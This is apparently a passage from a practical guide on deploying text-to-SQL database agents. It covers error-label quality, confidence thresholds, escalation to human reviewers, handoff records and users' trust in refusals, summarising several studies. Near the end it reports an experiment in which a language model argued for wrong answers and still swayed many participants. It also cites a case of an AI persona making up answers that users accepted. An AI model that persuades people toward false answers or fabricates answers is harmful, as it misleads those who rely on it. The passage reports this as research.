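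The stricter method exists because different queries can return the same result by coincidence. Liu and colleagues found 688 pairs of different questions in Spider whose reference queries gave identical results on the supplied database. Only three of those pairs still matched on the whole suite.

Replacing the usual labels with the stricter ones raised the measured error rate by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points, depending on the model and how the researchers split the questions. Two SQL experts disagreed with both error rates after judging 1,028 distinct answers from two of the models. The experts had to run each query and were not shown the reference query, the confidence score, or either automatic label. They agreed with each other on whether an answer was correct in 97.9 percent of cases.

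| Who or what judged the answers | Error rate, XiYan-32B | Error rate, Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| The test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| The two experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

Each system met the 10 percent error target when measured with its own labels, but the experts found twice that error rate in one system and 1.7 times that rate in the other. The test suite gave a lower error rate than the experts did for XiYan-32B and a higher one for Kwai-32B, so a company can't treat the error rate under the stricter label as a safe upper limit.

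Both automatic labels compare an answer with the same reference query, so both can err when that query is wrong. One question asks for the mobile number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case and finds nothing, because the database stores the names with capitals. Either method would mark a model wrong for returning the right number. Another reference query looks for the most economical car, but the database stores fuel figures as text, so the query sorts them alphabetically and returns a Citroën instead of a Mazda. An answer that made the same mistake would count as right, no matter how many databases the program tried.

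Other SQL experts checked a sample of the reference queries, and Liu and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 17.5 percent of the questions have a faulty reference query, with a plausible range of 12 to 23 percent.

The test suite also rejects answers for reasons that wouldn't matter to the person asking. When a language model sorted the 2,779 answers that the suite had rejected, it classed only 35 percent as real errors. It attributed 32 percent to faults in the reference query, 26 percent to questions with more than one reasonable reading, and 6 percent to data that no real database would contain. These labels are uncertain. The experts who checked reference queries confirmed a fault in 54.8 percent of the questions the language model had flagged, compared with 20.0 percent of those it had examined but not flagged.

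The main expert judgements are more direct evidence. The experts judged 17.7 percent of the answers that the suite accepted from XiYan-32B to be wrong, and 15.1 percent of those from Kwai-32B. They judged only about 37 and 36 percent of the rejected answers to be wrong, respectively.

For questions the experts found unclear, the table uses the test suite's label. Treating these questions differently changes the exact error rates, but under every alternative the researchers tried, the error rate based on the experts' judgments was still 6.2 to 11.9 percentage points higher than the rate based on the system's own labels. The experts judged only one run of two models on one benchmark, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. A company's gap could be larger or smaller, depending on the quality of its reference queries.

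### Why a score looks better under its own labels

An agreement score can also look more useful than it is when the same database supplies both the score and the labels. In the retail example, suppose someone asks for total Northwest sales in January. The only such order was both placed and shipped in January, so a query that filters on order date and one that filters on ship date both return $110.

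If five sampled queries use the order date and five use the ship date, all ten return the same result and the score is 1.0. The label is "right" whichever query the agent picks. But on another database, with an order placed on January 30 and shipped on February 2, the queries would split into two groups and the score would be 0.5. A query using the ship date would then count as wrong.

If the company takes both the score and the label from the first database, a high score goes with a right answer, and the score appears to work. If it takes the label from the second database instead, the same high score may go with a wrong answer. Conversely, a score of 0.5 from the second database looks too low when the label from the first database marks the answer as right.

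Liu and colleagues found this pattern in all 16 combinations of four agreement scores and four models. Each score had a higher AUROC when the labels came from the same databases used to produce the score. Scores based on token probabilities, which don't depend on query results, did not show this reversal.

Taking the agreement score from the test suite instead of the supplied database raised AUROC by 8.3 percentage points for XiYan-32B and 9.2 for Kwai-32B, measured against the suite's own labels. Measured against the experts' labels, which were independent of the suite, the gains were 1.5 and 7.0 points, and the 1.5-point gain could be due to chance.

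Under the experts' labels, the ordinary agreement score also did poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.56 for XiYan-32B and 0.63 for Kwai-32B, about 10 and 22 points lower than under labels from the supplied database. Liu and colleagues note that earlier studies of agreement, including those by Richardson and by Entezari Maleki and colleagues, also judged answers on a single database for each schema. Their reported AUROCs for agreement on results may therefore be too high.

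### Testing a real deployment

A company can test a working agent on its own data by adapting the expert check by Liu and colleagues:

1. **Draw the questions at random from the agent's log.** Include questions it answered, escalated and rejected, and record which department each came from. If many people asked the same thing in different words, count those questions together when judging how much evidence the sample provides.
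2. **Run the agent on every question and keep its answer, even if it would normally escalate.** Without the withheld answers, nobody can calculate what a lower threshold would have done.
3. **Have two people who know the data judge each answer separately.** They should run the query and consult the company's definitions, without seeing the confidence score or each other's verdicts. They need four possible verdicts: right, wrong, unclear question, and unable to judge.
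4. **Settle disagreements with the owner of the definition.** If one judge counts March revenue by order date and the other by ship date, the company has found an unwritten rule that the agent needs too.
5. **Set the threshold on one part of the questions and test it on the rest.** Report coverage, selective risk and the error rate over all questions, with a range for each.

If each judgement costs $15, the same as a review, labelling 200 questions twice costs $6,000, as much as 30 wrong answers at $200 each. An automatic comparison with reference queries would cost less, but the company would first have to check them by hand.

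Once the agent is in use, the company should keep checking random samples of the answers the agent gave without review. Reviewers see only escalated cases, so they can't find silent errors in the other answers. Suppose the agent answers 600 of 1,000 questions in a week, and the judges find 15 errors in a random sample of 150 answers. The estimated selective risk is 10 percent, with a plausible range of 6 to 16 percent, and the estimated error rate over all questions is 6 percent. If the judges checked only 50 answers and found no errors, the true rate could still be nearly 6 percent.

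Samples of escalated cases show whether the agent is too cautious. If a wrong answer costs $200 and a perfect review costs $15, escalating a group of questions is worthwhile when more than 7.5 percent of the withheld answers would have been wrong. At these prices, the agent should keep escalating a group even if 85 percent of its withheld answers were right, though reviewers may feel that it is wasting their time. If 97 percent were right, the company should lower the threshold for that group.

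The company should repeat the test after any change to the schema, model, prompt, glossary or group of users. It can start by running the old and new versions of the agent on the labelled questions, using a saved copy of the data so that new orders don't change the totals. The judges then need to check only the answers that differ. Scores can change even when answers don't, so the company also has to set the threshold again. If the change brings in new kinds of questions, the company needs a fresh sample from the log because the old set doesn't represent them.

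Some changes come without notice, such as the one the Chicago researchers suspected their model's provider had made. Running a small set of labelled questions every week would catch a sudden shift like this. Until the full test is complete, the agent can escalate every question that uses a changed table, or every question if the model has changed.

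## Handing the case to a reviewer

A threshold determines which answers the agent withholds, but not who should review them. Each escalated case has to reach someone who knows the missing fact, and it has to include the evidence that person needs to decide.

### Who can settle what

The person who asked the question knows what they meant. A data analyst can judge whether the query calculates it correctly. The data owner knows what the codes stand for, which definitions the company has approved, and whether any records are late.

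None of these reviewers can replace the others. An analyst may write an error-free query for the wrong quarter, and a manager who thinks RTN probably means "returned" is only guessing.

| Trigger | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings give different answers | The asker | Which reading they meant |
| Queries for the same reading disagree | An analyst | Which query is right, if any |
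| A check finds a doubtful join or a placeholder code in a total | An analyst | How to correct the query |
| A business term has no approved definition, or has two | The owner of the definition | Which rule applies |
| A stored code has no documented meaning | The owner of the table | What the code covers |
| Some of the data may not have arrived | The owner of the data feed | Whether the period is complete |
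| An access rule blocks part of the answer | The person who grants access | Whether the asker may see it |
| A mistake would be very expensive | An analyst, whatever the score | Whether to release the figure |

Some cases have two triggers. If a question has several readings and the queries for each reading also disagree, as in the worst of the four CLUES groups, the agent should go to the asker first, because the asker's choice of reading determines which query the analyst has to check.

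The table a figure comes from is a poor guide to the figure's importance. In *Keeping AI-Powered BI Honest*, which draws on a pilot of a system that wrote SQL for business users, Shetty (2026) recommends human approval for every query that uses a table on a high-impact list, such as those for revenue or employees. At the retailer, nearly every question uses the orders table, so this rule would escalate nearly everything. The agent could instead ask how the asker will use the figure, since the same table can supply a rough number for a conversation or a number for a published report.

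### How well people catch wrong queries

People who know SQL still submit many wrong queries when they start from an agent's draft. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 20 analysts and graduate students the same 12 BIRD questions. Ten used a commercial database agent that ran on GPT-4o, showed its SQL and let them edit it. The other ten wrote their own SQL in Snowflake's editor. Every question came with a hint naming the columns and operations to use.

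| | Started from the agent's SQL | Wrote SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Average time per question | 418 seconds | 629 seconds |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers that ran and looked plausible | 34 of 65 | 26 of 43 |

The agent saved time, but the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). For one participant, the agent timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that session, the agent's users got 50 percent right.

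One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten agent users submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted people with the surname Adams. The query returned 39 instead of 21, an error that isn't apparent from the number alone.

Ipeirotis and Zheng could analyse the spoken commentary of 11 people, four of whom used the agent. These people checked tables and columns on nearly every question, whether or not they answered it correctly. When agent users expressed satisfaction during a question, their final answer was wrong in 10 of 23 cases. Confusion was more informative, as they got 31 percent of questions right when they voiced it and 67 percent when they didn't. With only four people, these figures are rough, but they suggest that a review form should let people record doubts as well as a verdict.

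The study can't show what share of the agent's mistakes people caught, because nobody logged the agent's first draft of each query. Participants earned $100 regardless of how many answers they got right. Newer models would make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but the mistakes they do make may be no easier to spot.

A company shouldn't assume that its reviewers will catch every wrong answer. At the earlier prices of $15 for a review and $200 for a wrong answer, the best confidence threshold for escalating falls from 92.5 to 85 percent if reviewers miss half of the wrong answers.

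### Whether explanations help

Two older studies tested tools that explain a query, and their results seem to conflict. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2023), Ning, Tian and colleagues gave 26 people wrong queries from now-obsolete models and asked them to correct as many as they could in 45 minutes. The kind of help varied randomly between queries.

| Help available | Queries corrected | Average time for a correct repair |
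|---|---|---|
| None, only the SQL to edit | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation in plain language | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Dialogue with a chatbot | 53% | 129 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant. People corrected only 30 percent of the hard queries on average. Most participants said the step-by-step explanation helped them find errors, but half said it didn't help them repair any. The tool let them replace a column or value but not add or reorganize a clause, and it gave them little help checking whether a repair had worked. Experienced SQL users ignored the explanations about half the time.

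*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that explains each step of a query, highlights the columns it mentions and shows the intermediate result. A user who spots a wrong step can rewrite its description in plain language, and the system changes the SQL to match. Thirty people, half of whom had never used SQL, tried it along with the step-by-step and chatbot tools that Ning and colleagues had tested. Of the tasks they completed, they got 85 percent right with SQLucid, 67 percent with the older step-by-step tool and 56 percent with the chatbot.

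Ning and colleagues included a group who edited the SQL with no other help, and explanations did not clearly beat that. Tian and colleagues had no such group, so their results show that SQLucid beats two other tools but leave open whether it beats giving an analyst a plain editor. Their system also wrote a correct query at the first attempt in about half the tasks, whereas every query in Ning and colleagues' earlier study was wrong.

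Intermediate results may mainly save time. In a follow-up with eight people, those who saw only the text explanation got 81.6 percent of their completed tasks right. Adding highlighting and intermediate results raised that accuracy only to 84.3 percent, but it increased the number of tasks completed from 4.9 to 6.4 out of 8. An analyst will probably use such explanations to find a fault quickly, while a reviewer who can't read SQL depends on them entirely.

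### What to put in the handoff record

The handoff record is the information that the agent passes to the reviewer. Each part of it should prevent a particular failure.

| How a review can fail | What to include |
|---|---|
| The reviewer checks the SQL against the agent's paraphrase, which is already wrong | The asker's original words, next to the agent's reading |
| The reviewer doesn't think of another reading | The readings that the agent rejected, with reasons |
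| The figure comes from the wrong source | The tables and definitions used |
| A clause looks right but selects the wrong rows, as with "Adam" | The SQL, with an explanation of each clause |
| The reviewer can't tell where rows went missing or whether a repair worked | The number of rows after each clause, updated after every edit |
| The reviewer has to repeat the agent's diagnosis | The trigger for the escalation and the evidence behind it |
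| The reviewer glances at the query and approves it | The specific decision that the agent needs |

Code should generate the explanation of the query from the SQL itself, as SQLucid does with a fixed grammar. An explanation written by a language model might describe the intended query instead of the actual one. If the query filters on ship_date but the explanation refers to orders placed in March, the explanation hides the mistake from the reviewer.

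Suppose the request for Tacoma's returned orders has produced an empty list, and the glossary doesn't define RTN. The agent has run the diagnosis described earlier and sends this record to the owner of the orders table:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Does the status RTN mean that the customer returned the order? Does it cover anything else, such as exchanges? |
| Possible replies | Returns only / returns and something else / something different / I don't know |
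| Needed by | Noon on Friday, May 15, 2026 |
| Original words | "Give me a list of returned orders at the Tacoma store in March." |
| Agent's reading | Orders that customers placed at Tacoma from March 1 to 31, 2026, and later returned |
| Rejected reading | Orders that customers brought back during March, whenever they had placed them. The table has no return dates. |
| Tables and definitions | orders and stores, joined on store_id. The glossary has no entry for "returned" or RTN. |
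| Trigger | The query found no rows, and no order at any store has the status "returned". |
| Evidence | The status column contains OK six times and RTN once. |
| Other checks | The asker may see all of Tacoma's orders. Tacoma's data is complete up to April 2. |
| Proposed change | Replace "returned" with RTN in the status condition |
| Draft answer | Hidden until the reviewer replies |

The record also includes the query, with each clause explained:

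| Clause | In plain words | Rows left |
|---|---|---|
| `FROM orders o JOIN stores s ON o.store_id = s.store_id` | Take every order and attach its store | 7 |
| `WHERE s.store_name = 'Tacoma'` | Keep orders at Tacoma | 3 |
| `AND o.order_date >= '2026-03-01' AND o.order_date < '2026-04-01'` | Keep orders placed in March 2026 | 2 |
| `AND o.status = 'returned'` | Keep orders with the status "returned" | 0 |
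| `SELECT o.order_id` | List the order numbers | 0 |

The owner can answer from the first two lines without reading any SQL. If the reply is "returns only", the agent changes the status to RTN, runs the query again and tells the asker: "Customers have returned one of the orders they placed at Tacoma in March (order 505, $80). This includes returns recorded up to April 2."

Suppose the reviewer gets only the SQL, the words "no rows" and a confidence score of 0.9. The score could easily be that high, since most sampled queries might copy the word "returned" from the question. The store, dates and join are all correct, and the status condition looks like a sensible way to find returned orders. A reviewer who doesn't check the stored values will probably approve the answer "no returns".

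Reviews in Shetty's pilot failed in much the same way. Reviewers glanced at the SQL, found it plausible and passed the answer on. Two weeks later, the finance team would find a number that didn't match its own. Shetty gives no error rates, but recommends showing reviewers a single screen with the original question, the measures involved, the filters in everyday terms and the expected form of the result.

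### Whether to show the draft answer first

A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may look for reasons to accept it. Database research offers only indirect evidence for this. Ipeirotis and Zheng's participants got fewer questions right when they started from the agent's SQL, which fits this explanation, but the timeouts, the fixed payment or chance could also explain the gap. Participants who wrote their own queries were right no more often when they sounded satisfied, so people can be wrongly confident without a draft from an agent.

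Hiding the draft makes reviews slower, and the extra time is worthwhile only if enough drafts are wrong. In this invented example, a wrong answer costs $200 and reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one.

| | Draft shown first | Reviewer works out the answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review | $10 | $15 |
| Share of wrong drafts missed | 30% | 15% |
| Average total cost if 10% of drafts are wrong | $16 | $18 |
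| Average total cost if 40% of drafts are wrong | $34 | $27 |

At these rates, hiding the draft is better when more than one in six drafts is wrong. Many drafts in escalated cases will probably be wrong, so hiding them will often be worthwhile if it does halve the number of missed errors.

The Tacoma record includes the query and the proposed change, but the owner has to say what RTN means before seeing which order the new query finds. An analyst checking a sales total could likewise choose the date column and decide how to treat returns before seeing the agent's figure.

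A company can measure how seeing the draft first affects reviewers by using old questions whose answers it knows, so that no asker receives a planted error. It would randomly assign reviewers to see the draft either at the start or only after giving their own answer, with right and wrong drafts mixed. Each group would need to judge about 120 wrong drafts for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between catching 70 and 85 percent of errors. More would be needed if a few reviewers did all the work, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

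### Four things to check

An agent can report a correct number without answering the question properly. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the online marketplace Thumbtack, describes a request to compare first-quarter revenue with the year before. The agent's headline figures were within about 0.3 percent of the expert answer, but it had used the wrong source table. It also hadn't split revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project, a breakdown the experts required to explain the change.

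The more capable of two versions of the agent gave a complete, plausible answer in all 30 of its runs on finance questions, but it didn't use the required source table in 15 of them and skipped the required breakdown in 27. A reviewer who compared only the final figure with a known total could miss both problems.

Kolli and colleagues divide human review into four dimensions. The examples of mistakes here come from the invented retailer.

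| Dimension | What to check | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Question interpretation | Measure, scope, period, segment and the decision the answer will inform | The agent uses the calendar quarter for a target set by financial quarter |
| SQL and data sourcing | Tables, joins, filters, level of detail and calculations | The total comes from an old copy of the orders table |
| Insight reasoning | Whether the results support the explanation | The agent blames Tacoma's returns on slow delivery, with only one returned order as evidence |
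| Output quality | Whether the answer is complete, readable, properly qualified and useful | The answer leaves out that RTN also covers exchanges |

For the Tacoma list, the reviewer needs to check only the meaning of a status code and the wording of the answer. Insight reasoning matters when someone asks why sales fell. A form could let the reviewer mark each dimension "yes", "partial", "no" or "unknown", the four verdicts that Kolli and colleagues use for automatic scoring. An analyst who can confirm the joins but doesn't know the revenue rule can then record both, instead of approving or rejecting the whole answer.

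The checklist is a sensible way to organize a review, but Kolli and colleagues didn't test whether it helps reviewers catch more errors. They also didn't measure how often two experts agree on the verdicts.

### Capacity and waiting time

The times that Ipeirotis and Zheng measured give a rough idea of the workload. If an agent receives 1,000 questions a week and escalates 400, reviewers need about 46 hours a week at 418 seconds a case, or 70 hours at 629 seconds, which is more than one full-time job in either case. Cases on a large company database could take longer, since the participants worked with small databases and had hints, but a case that needs only the meaning of one code could take a minute.

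Waiting time rises steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. Let *λ* be the number of cases that arrive per hour and *μ* the number one reviewer can finish per hour. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average time from arrival to completion is

T = 1/(μ − λ).

The table applies this to a reviewer who takes 10 minutes per case on average.

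| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 4.5 | 75% | 40 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours |

The wait doubles when arrivals rise from 5 to 5.5 cases an hour, and at 6 or more the queue keeps growing. A company that escalates every question after changing models needs extra reviewers on those days, or it should change models when few people are asking questions.

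Reviewing cases in order of arrival can make delays cost more than necessary. Suppose a stock question takes 10 minutes to review and costs the company $20 per hour of delay, while a figure for the board takes an hour and costs $60 per hour of delay. The delays cost about $73 in total if the reviewer starts with the stock question, and about $83 if the reviewer starts with the board's figure. The general rule is to divide each case's hourly cost of delay by its review time and start with the case that has the highest result. A fixed deadline can override this rule.

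### When nobody responds

The agent must never treat silence as approval. Every case needs a deadline and a backup reviewer who receives it if the first doesn't reply in time. For the Tacoma request, the owner of the orders table might have until Thursday afternoon before the case goes to the backup.

If nobody has replied by noon on Friday, the agent can tell the asker what it has established: "Customers placed two orders at Tacoma in March. One has the status RTN, and I'm still waiting to hear what that means." The case stays open and is logged as unanswered, since nobody has approved or rejected anything.

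Sometimes the asker doesn't reply to a clarifying question. Passing the question to an analyst doesn't help, because the analyst doesn't know what the asker meant either. The agent can give the totals for both quarters with their dates and close the case.

Reviewers also need an acceptable way to say they don't know. In Shetty's pilot, they approved doubtful queries because rejecting them felt rude and they had no other option. Shetty recommends a button that sends the case and the reviewer's concern to a domain expert. The "I don't know" reply in the Tacoma record has the same purpose, and it should restart the time limit for the next person.

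### Review requests in current products

Databricks' *Test and monitor a Genie Agent* describes a "Request review" button under each answer. The asker can add a comment, and someone who manages the agent can read the exchange and confirm or correct the answer. The asker can follow the request on a monitoring page. Databricks provides a query that lists the past 30 days of review activity, which a company can use to set up alerts.

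The button helps only when the asker suspects a mistake, and they have no reason to suspect one when the error is silent. A company that wants the agent to escalate doubtful answers automatically has to add its own triggers. The documented review feature has no deadlines or backup reviewers.

Reviewers may not be allowed to see what they need. If a conversation is private, Databricks lets managers see the asker's questions but not the full conversation or the results. In the Databricks forum post *Genie Agent Mode Visibility vs Standard Mode Monitoring*, simmitil quotes a product warning that agent mode hides responses from managers because the responses may contain data obtained with other users' credentials.

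The handoff record should contain only data that the reviewer may see. When the reviewer has wider access than the asker, the answer also needs checking. For example, an analyst who corrects the Tacoma manager's query may get a total that includes Spokane, which the manager isn't allowed to see. The agent should rerun the corrected query under the manager's account before it sends the figure.

### Saving the result for next time

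Once the owner has confirmed what RTN means, nobody should have to ask again. The company can save three things from the case, and each needs different treatment.

The definition goes into the glossary, where it also helps with other questions, such as those about Spokane's returns or net sales. The corrected query goes into a collection of approved queries, with the store and dates as blanks to fill in. The answer, order 505, goes only into the log, because it could change if another customer returns a March order.

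Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* describes a collection in which each entry pairs a question with its SQL and can record who verified it and when. When someone asks a similar question, the agent bases its new query on the saved one, and the response identifies which one it used. Microsoft's *Prepare your data for AI* describes a narrower version for Power BI, its reporting product, in which set phrases trigger a chart that a person has approved. With Databricks, a reviewer has to save a corrected query as an instruction or test question, because feedback alone doesn't change how the agent behaves.

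Saved queries can also reveal definitions. Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries* gives the example of a query that counts last month's active users. The system infers what "active" means from the SQL and suggests a filter that other queries can use. At the retailer, any suggested filter should need the owner's approval, because a filter that was right for one question could be too narrow for another.

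A mistake in a saved query, like one in a template, affects everyone who asks a similar question, so a second analyst should check each query before the company saves it. According to Snowflake's *Suggestions for semantic models and views*, the system proposes new entries partly because similar queries come up often. Frequent use isn't enough to show that a query is correct, because people can repeat a wrong query as often as a right one.

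The agent can also choose the wrong entry because two questions are similar. "Orders from March that customers returned" and "orders that customers returned in March" share nearly all their words, but the first depends on the order date and the second on a return date that the retailer doesn't record. The saved entry should state which date it uses and list the rejected reading as a question it doesn't answer.

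Reviewed questions are also useful for testing later versions of the agent. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst evaluations* uses verified queries as the test set, and Databricks lets a reviewer save a question as a benchmark. Databricks lists an empty result among the grounds for rating an answer "Bad", so a correct list of Spokane's March returns could fail the test because it has no rows. Asking for the number of returns should avoid this, because the result is then a row containing 0.

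Each saved query also needs an owner and a list of the definitions and columns it depends on. If the retailer later starts using RTN for exchanges too, every query that relies on the old meaning should go back to a reviewer before the agent uses it again.

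## Whether declining to answer improves trust

Users can see when an agent declines to answer, but they can't see its silent errors. Suppose one agent answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, while another declines 20 of them and gets 8 of the remaining 80 wrong. The second agent makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but its users can complain about 20 refusals, while the first agent's users are unaware of its errors.

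The hope is that askers will understand why the second agent declines and have more trust in the answers it does give. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers use "trust" to mean several things.

### Four outcomes

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes: trust, reliance, appropriate reliance, and the decision that follows. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. Whether that reliance is appropriate depends on whether the advice is accurate.

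| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | Ask people to rate the agent | They may like an agent because it always answers |
| Acceptance of later answers | Count how often they use the next figure | The figure may be wrong |
| Acceptance of right answers only | Compare how often they use right and wrong figures | It ignores the questions the agent declined |
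| Quality of decisions | Check whether they decided well | Much besides the agent affects a decision |

If a manager acts on every figure, acceptance is complete whether the agent is right 95 percent of the time or 60 percent. Refusals may also lead to better decisions even when the manager complains about them.

### How people rate a refusal

Refusals do badly on reported satisfaction. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, along with AI responses. Some responses were correct, some were plausible but false, and four of the five groups also saw refusals. Those four groups differed in how often the AI refused and whether it gave a reason.

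Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. They also rated the answers of an AI that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that never refused.

Participants who strongly preferred definite answers gave lower overall ratings to systems that declined to answer. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so the people who most dislike refusals may also most need protection from wrong figures.

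The experiment measured ratings, not what happens when someone acts on a false answer. People may use an answer even when they suspect it is wrong. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI persona made up answers to 52 percent of unanswerable questions, and users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases.

A field study found more favorable results. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers policy questions from over 4,000 World Bank reports. When the reports don't support an answer, it says "I don't know", gives a short reason and suggests other ways to ask. About 2,200 professionals used it over five months. In 20 interviews, the researchers found that people took these refusals as a sign that the assistant was trustworthy and as an indication of what it covered.

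No group used a version that always answered, so the study can't show that the refusals caused this trust. Users also asked fewer than two questions each on average, which gave most of them little chance to tire of refusals. Still, professionals who have to defend a figure may value a refusal more than people rating answers to general-knowledge questions do.

### Whether people accept the next answer

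Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people use advice after an AI has declined to give any. They recruited 600 people online and analyzed 455 who passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Every decision had four or five options, two of them good.

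The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI that always gave advice or one that sometimes declined to. For each decision, participants chose an option, saw the AI's response, and then kept or changed their choice. They never learned whether they were right.

| Tasks | AI that always advised | AI that sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Confirmed good choices and corrected poor ones | The same |
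| 3 to 6 | On two random tasks, recommended a good option other than the participant's choice | On two random tasks, showed "No advice available." |
| 7 and 8 | Always recommended a good option other than the participant's choice | The same |

The main measure was how often people switched to the recommended option on the last two tasks, when both groups received the same kind of advice. The researchers expected the effect to depend on how expert people felt. They counted the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, about a quarter of the sample, as experts.

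| | Always advised | Sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice on tasks 7 and 8, self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Accepted advice on tasks 7 and 8, others | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden from 1 to 5, self-rated experts | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden from 1 to 5, others | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Acceptance rose by 15.1 percentage points among self-rated experts and fell by 5.3 points among the others. The difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.016 with controls for factors such as initial confidence, and 0.027 without). With the controls, the effect of abstention was about 19 points more favorable for experts than for others, with a plausible range of roughly 4 to 34 points.

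The drop among the others could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of 3. Reliably detecting a drop of 5.3 points would take about 1,150 independent decisions in each group, but the study had fewer than 400, with two from each person.

People's ratings of their own skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy before seeing advice did not. The result depends on counting only the most confident people as experts. When a lower cutoff counted nearly half the participants as experts, the difference between the groups was much smaller and no longer significant.

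Abstention seems to have maintained experts' willingness to accept advice rather than increased it. Among experts who had first picked a poor option, both groups accepted advice at similar rates early on, 61 percent with the AI that would later decline to answer and 57 percent with the AI that always advised. Later, acceptance was 67 percent with the AI that sometimes declined but had dropped to 41 percent with the other.

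### Mental burden and constant disagreement

Wolczynski and colleagues propose that experts tire of comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment, and that they get a rest when the AI occasionally gives no advice. After the last task, participants rated how demanding it was to understand the AI, judge when to rely on it and pick out what mattered. Experts reported about 20 percent less burden with the AI that sometimes declined, while the other participants reported no difference. People who reported less burden also accepted more advice.

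The researchers estimate that lower burden raised experts' acceptance by 2.3 points, which explains only a small share of the 15-point gap. They found almost no effect of abstention through other routes, but they assumed in their model that any such effect was the same for experts and non-experts. If abstention raised acceptance among experts and lowered it among non-experts, the two effects could have cancelled out. Participants also rated the burden after deciding whether to accept the advice, so their ratings may partly reflect those decisions.

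Experts may instead have grown tired of an AI that kept contradicting them. When the AI that sometimes declined gave no advice, the AI that always advised recommended a different good option, even to people who had already chosen well. By the end of task 6, the AI that always advised had disagreed with participants about three times on average, compared with once for the other AI.

The researchers found no sign that experts who faced more disagreement accepted less advice. But this test covered only 55 people, and its margin of error is wide enough that two extra disagreements could account for the whole effect. An AI that always advised but didn't push people from one good option to another might also have kept the experts' attention.

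### What the abstention cost

All the advice in this experiment was correct, and the AI declined at random. Every refusal therefore withheld useful advice, and the effect on accuracy was predictable.

| Right final answers | Always advised | Sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks 3 to 6, self-rated experts | 85% | 82% |
| Tasks 3 to 6, others | 93% | 84% |
| Tasks 7 and 8, self-rated experts | 78% | 87% |
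| Tasks 7 and 8, others | 90% | 85% |

Over these six tasks, experts got about five right with either AI, because their gain at the end made up for the earlier loss. The others got about 5.1 right with the AI that sometimes declined and 5.5 with the one that always advised.

A useful database agent would decline to answer mainly when its answer was likely to be wrong. To isolate how people react to refusals, the experiment leaves out the benefit of avoiding wrong answers. It therefore can't show whether people are better off with a refusal than with a confident wrong answer.

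### Trust in an assistant that keeps being wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people stop relying on an agent that gave wrong answers only if someone tells them which answers were wrong. If wrong answers did make askers stop relying on an agent, a company would have a strong reason to let it decline to answer.

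Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured how often people switched to the model's answer.

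In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, which they had felt unsure about, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 percent of them to switch answers, when about 40 percent might have switched by chance. Yet they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the assistant that had always been right.

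Later experiments removed the feedback and used questions that participants had answered correctly and with confidence.

| Last question | Told the correct answers? | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
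| Participant was confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the assistant's influence. People relied on it heavily at first, and relied on it less only after they saw evidence of mistakes.

The model was instructed to persuade, unlike a database agent. It changed 42 percent of confident, correct answers when it held a conversation, but 17 percent when it only stated its answer. A bare total might therefore persuade less than a fluent explanation. But someone who asks for a sales total usually has no answer of their own to defend.

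People who use a database agent are mostly in the same position as the participants who received no feedback, because they don't see silent errors. High acceptance is therefore not evidence that the agent is accurate. When judges find a wrong figure in the random checks of unreviewed answers described earlier, the company can tell the person who received it. This corrects the figure and gives that person some basis for deciding how much to rely on the agent.

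### What an answer does to the asker's own doubt

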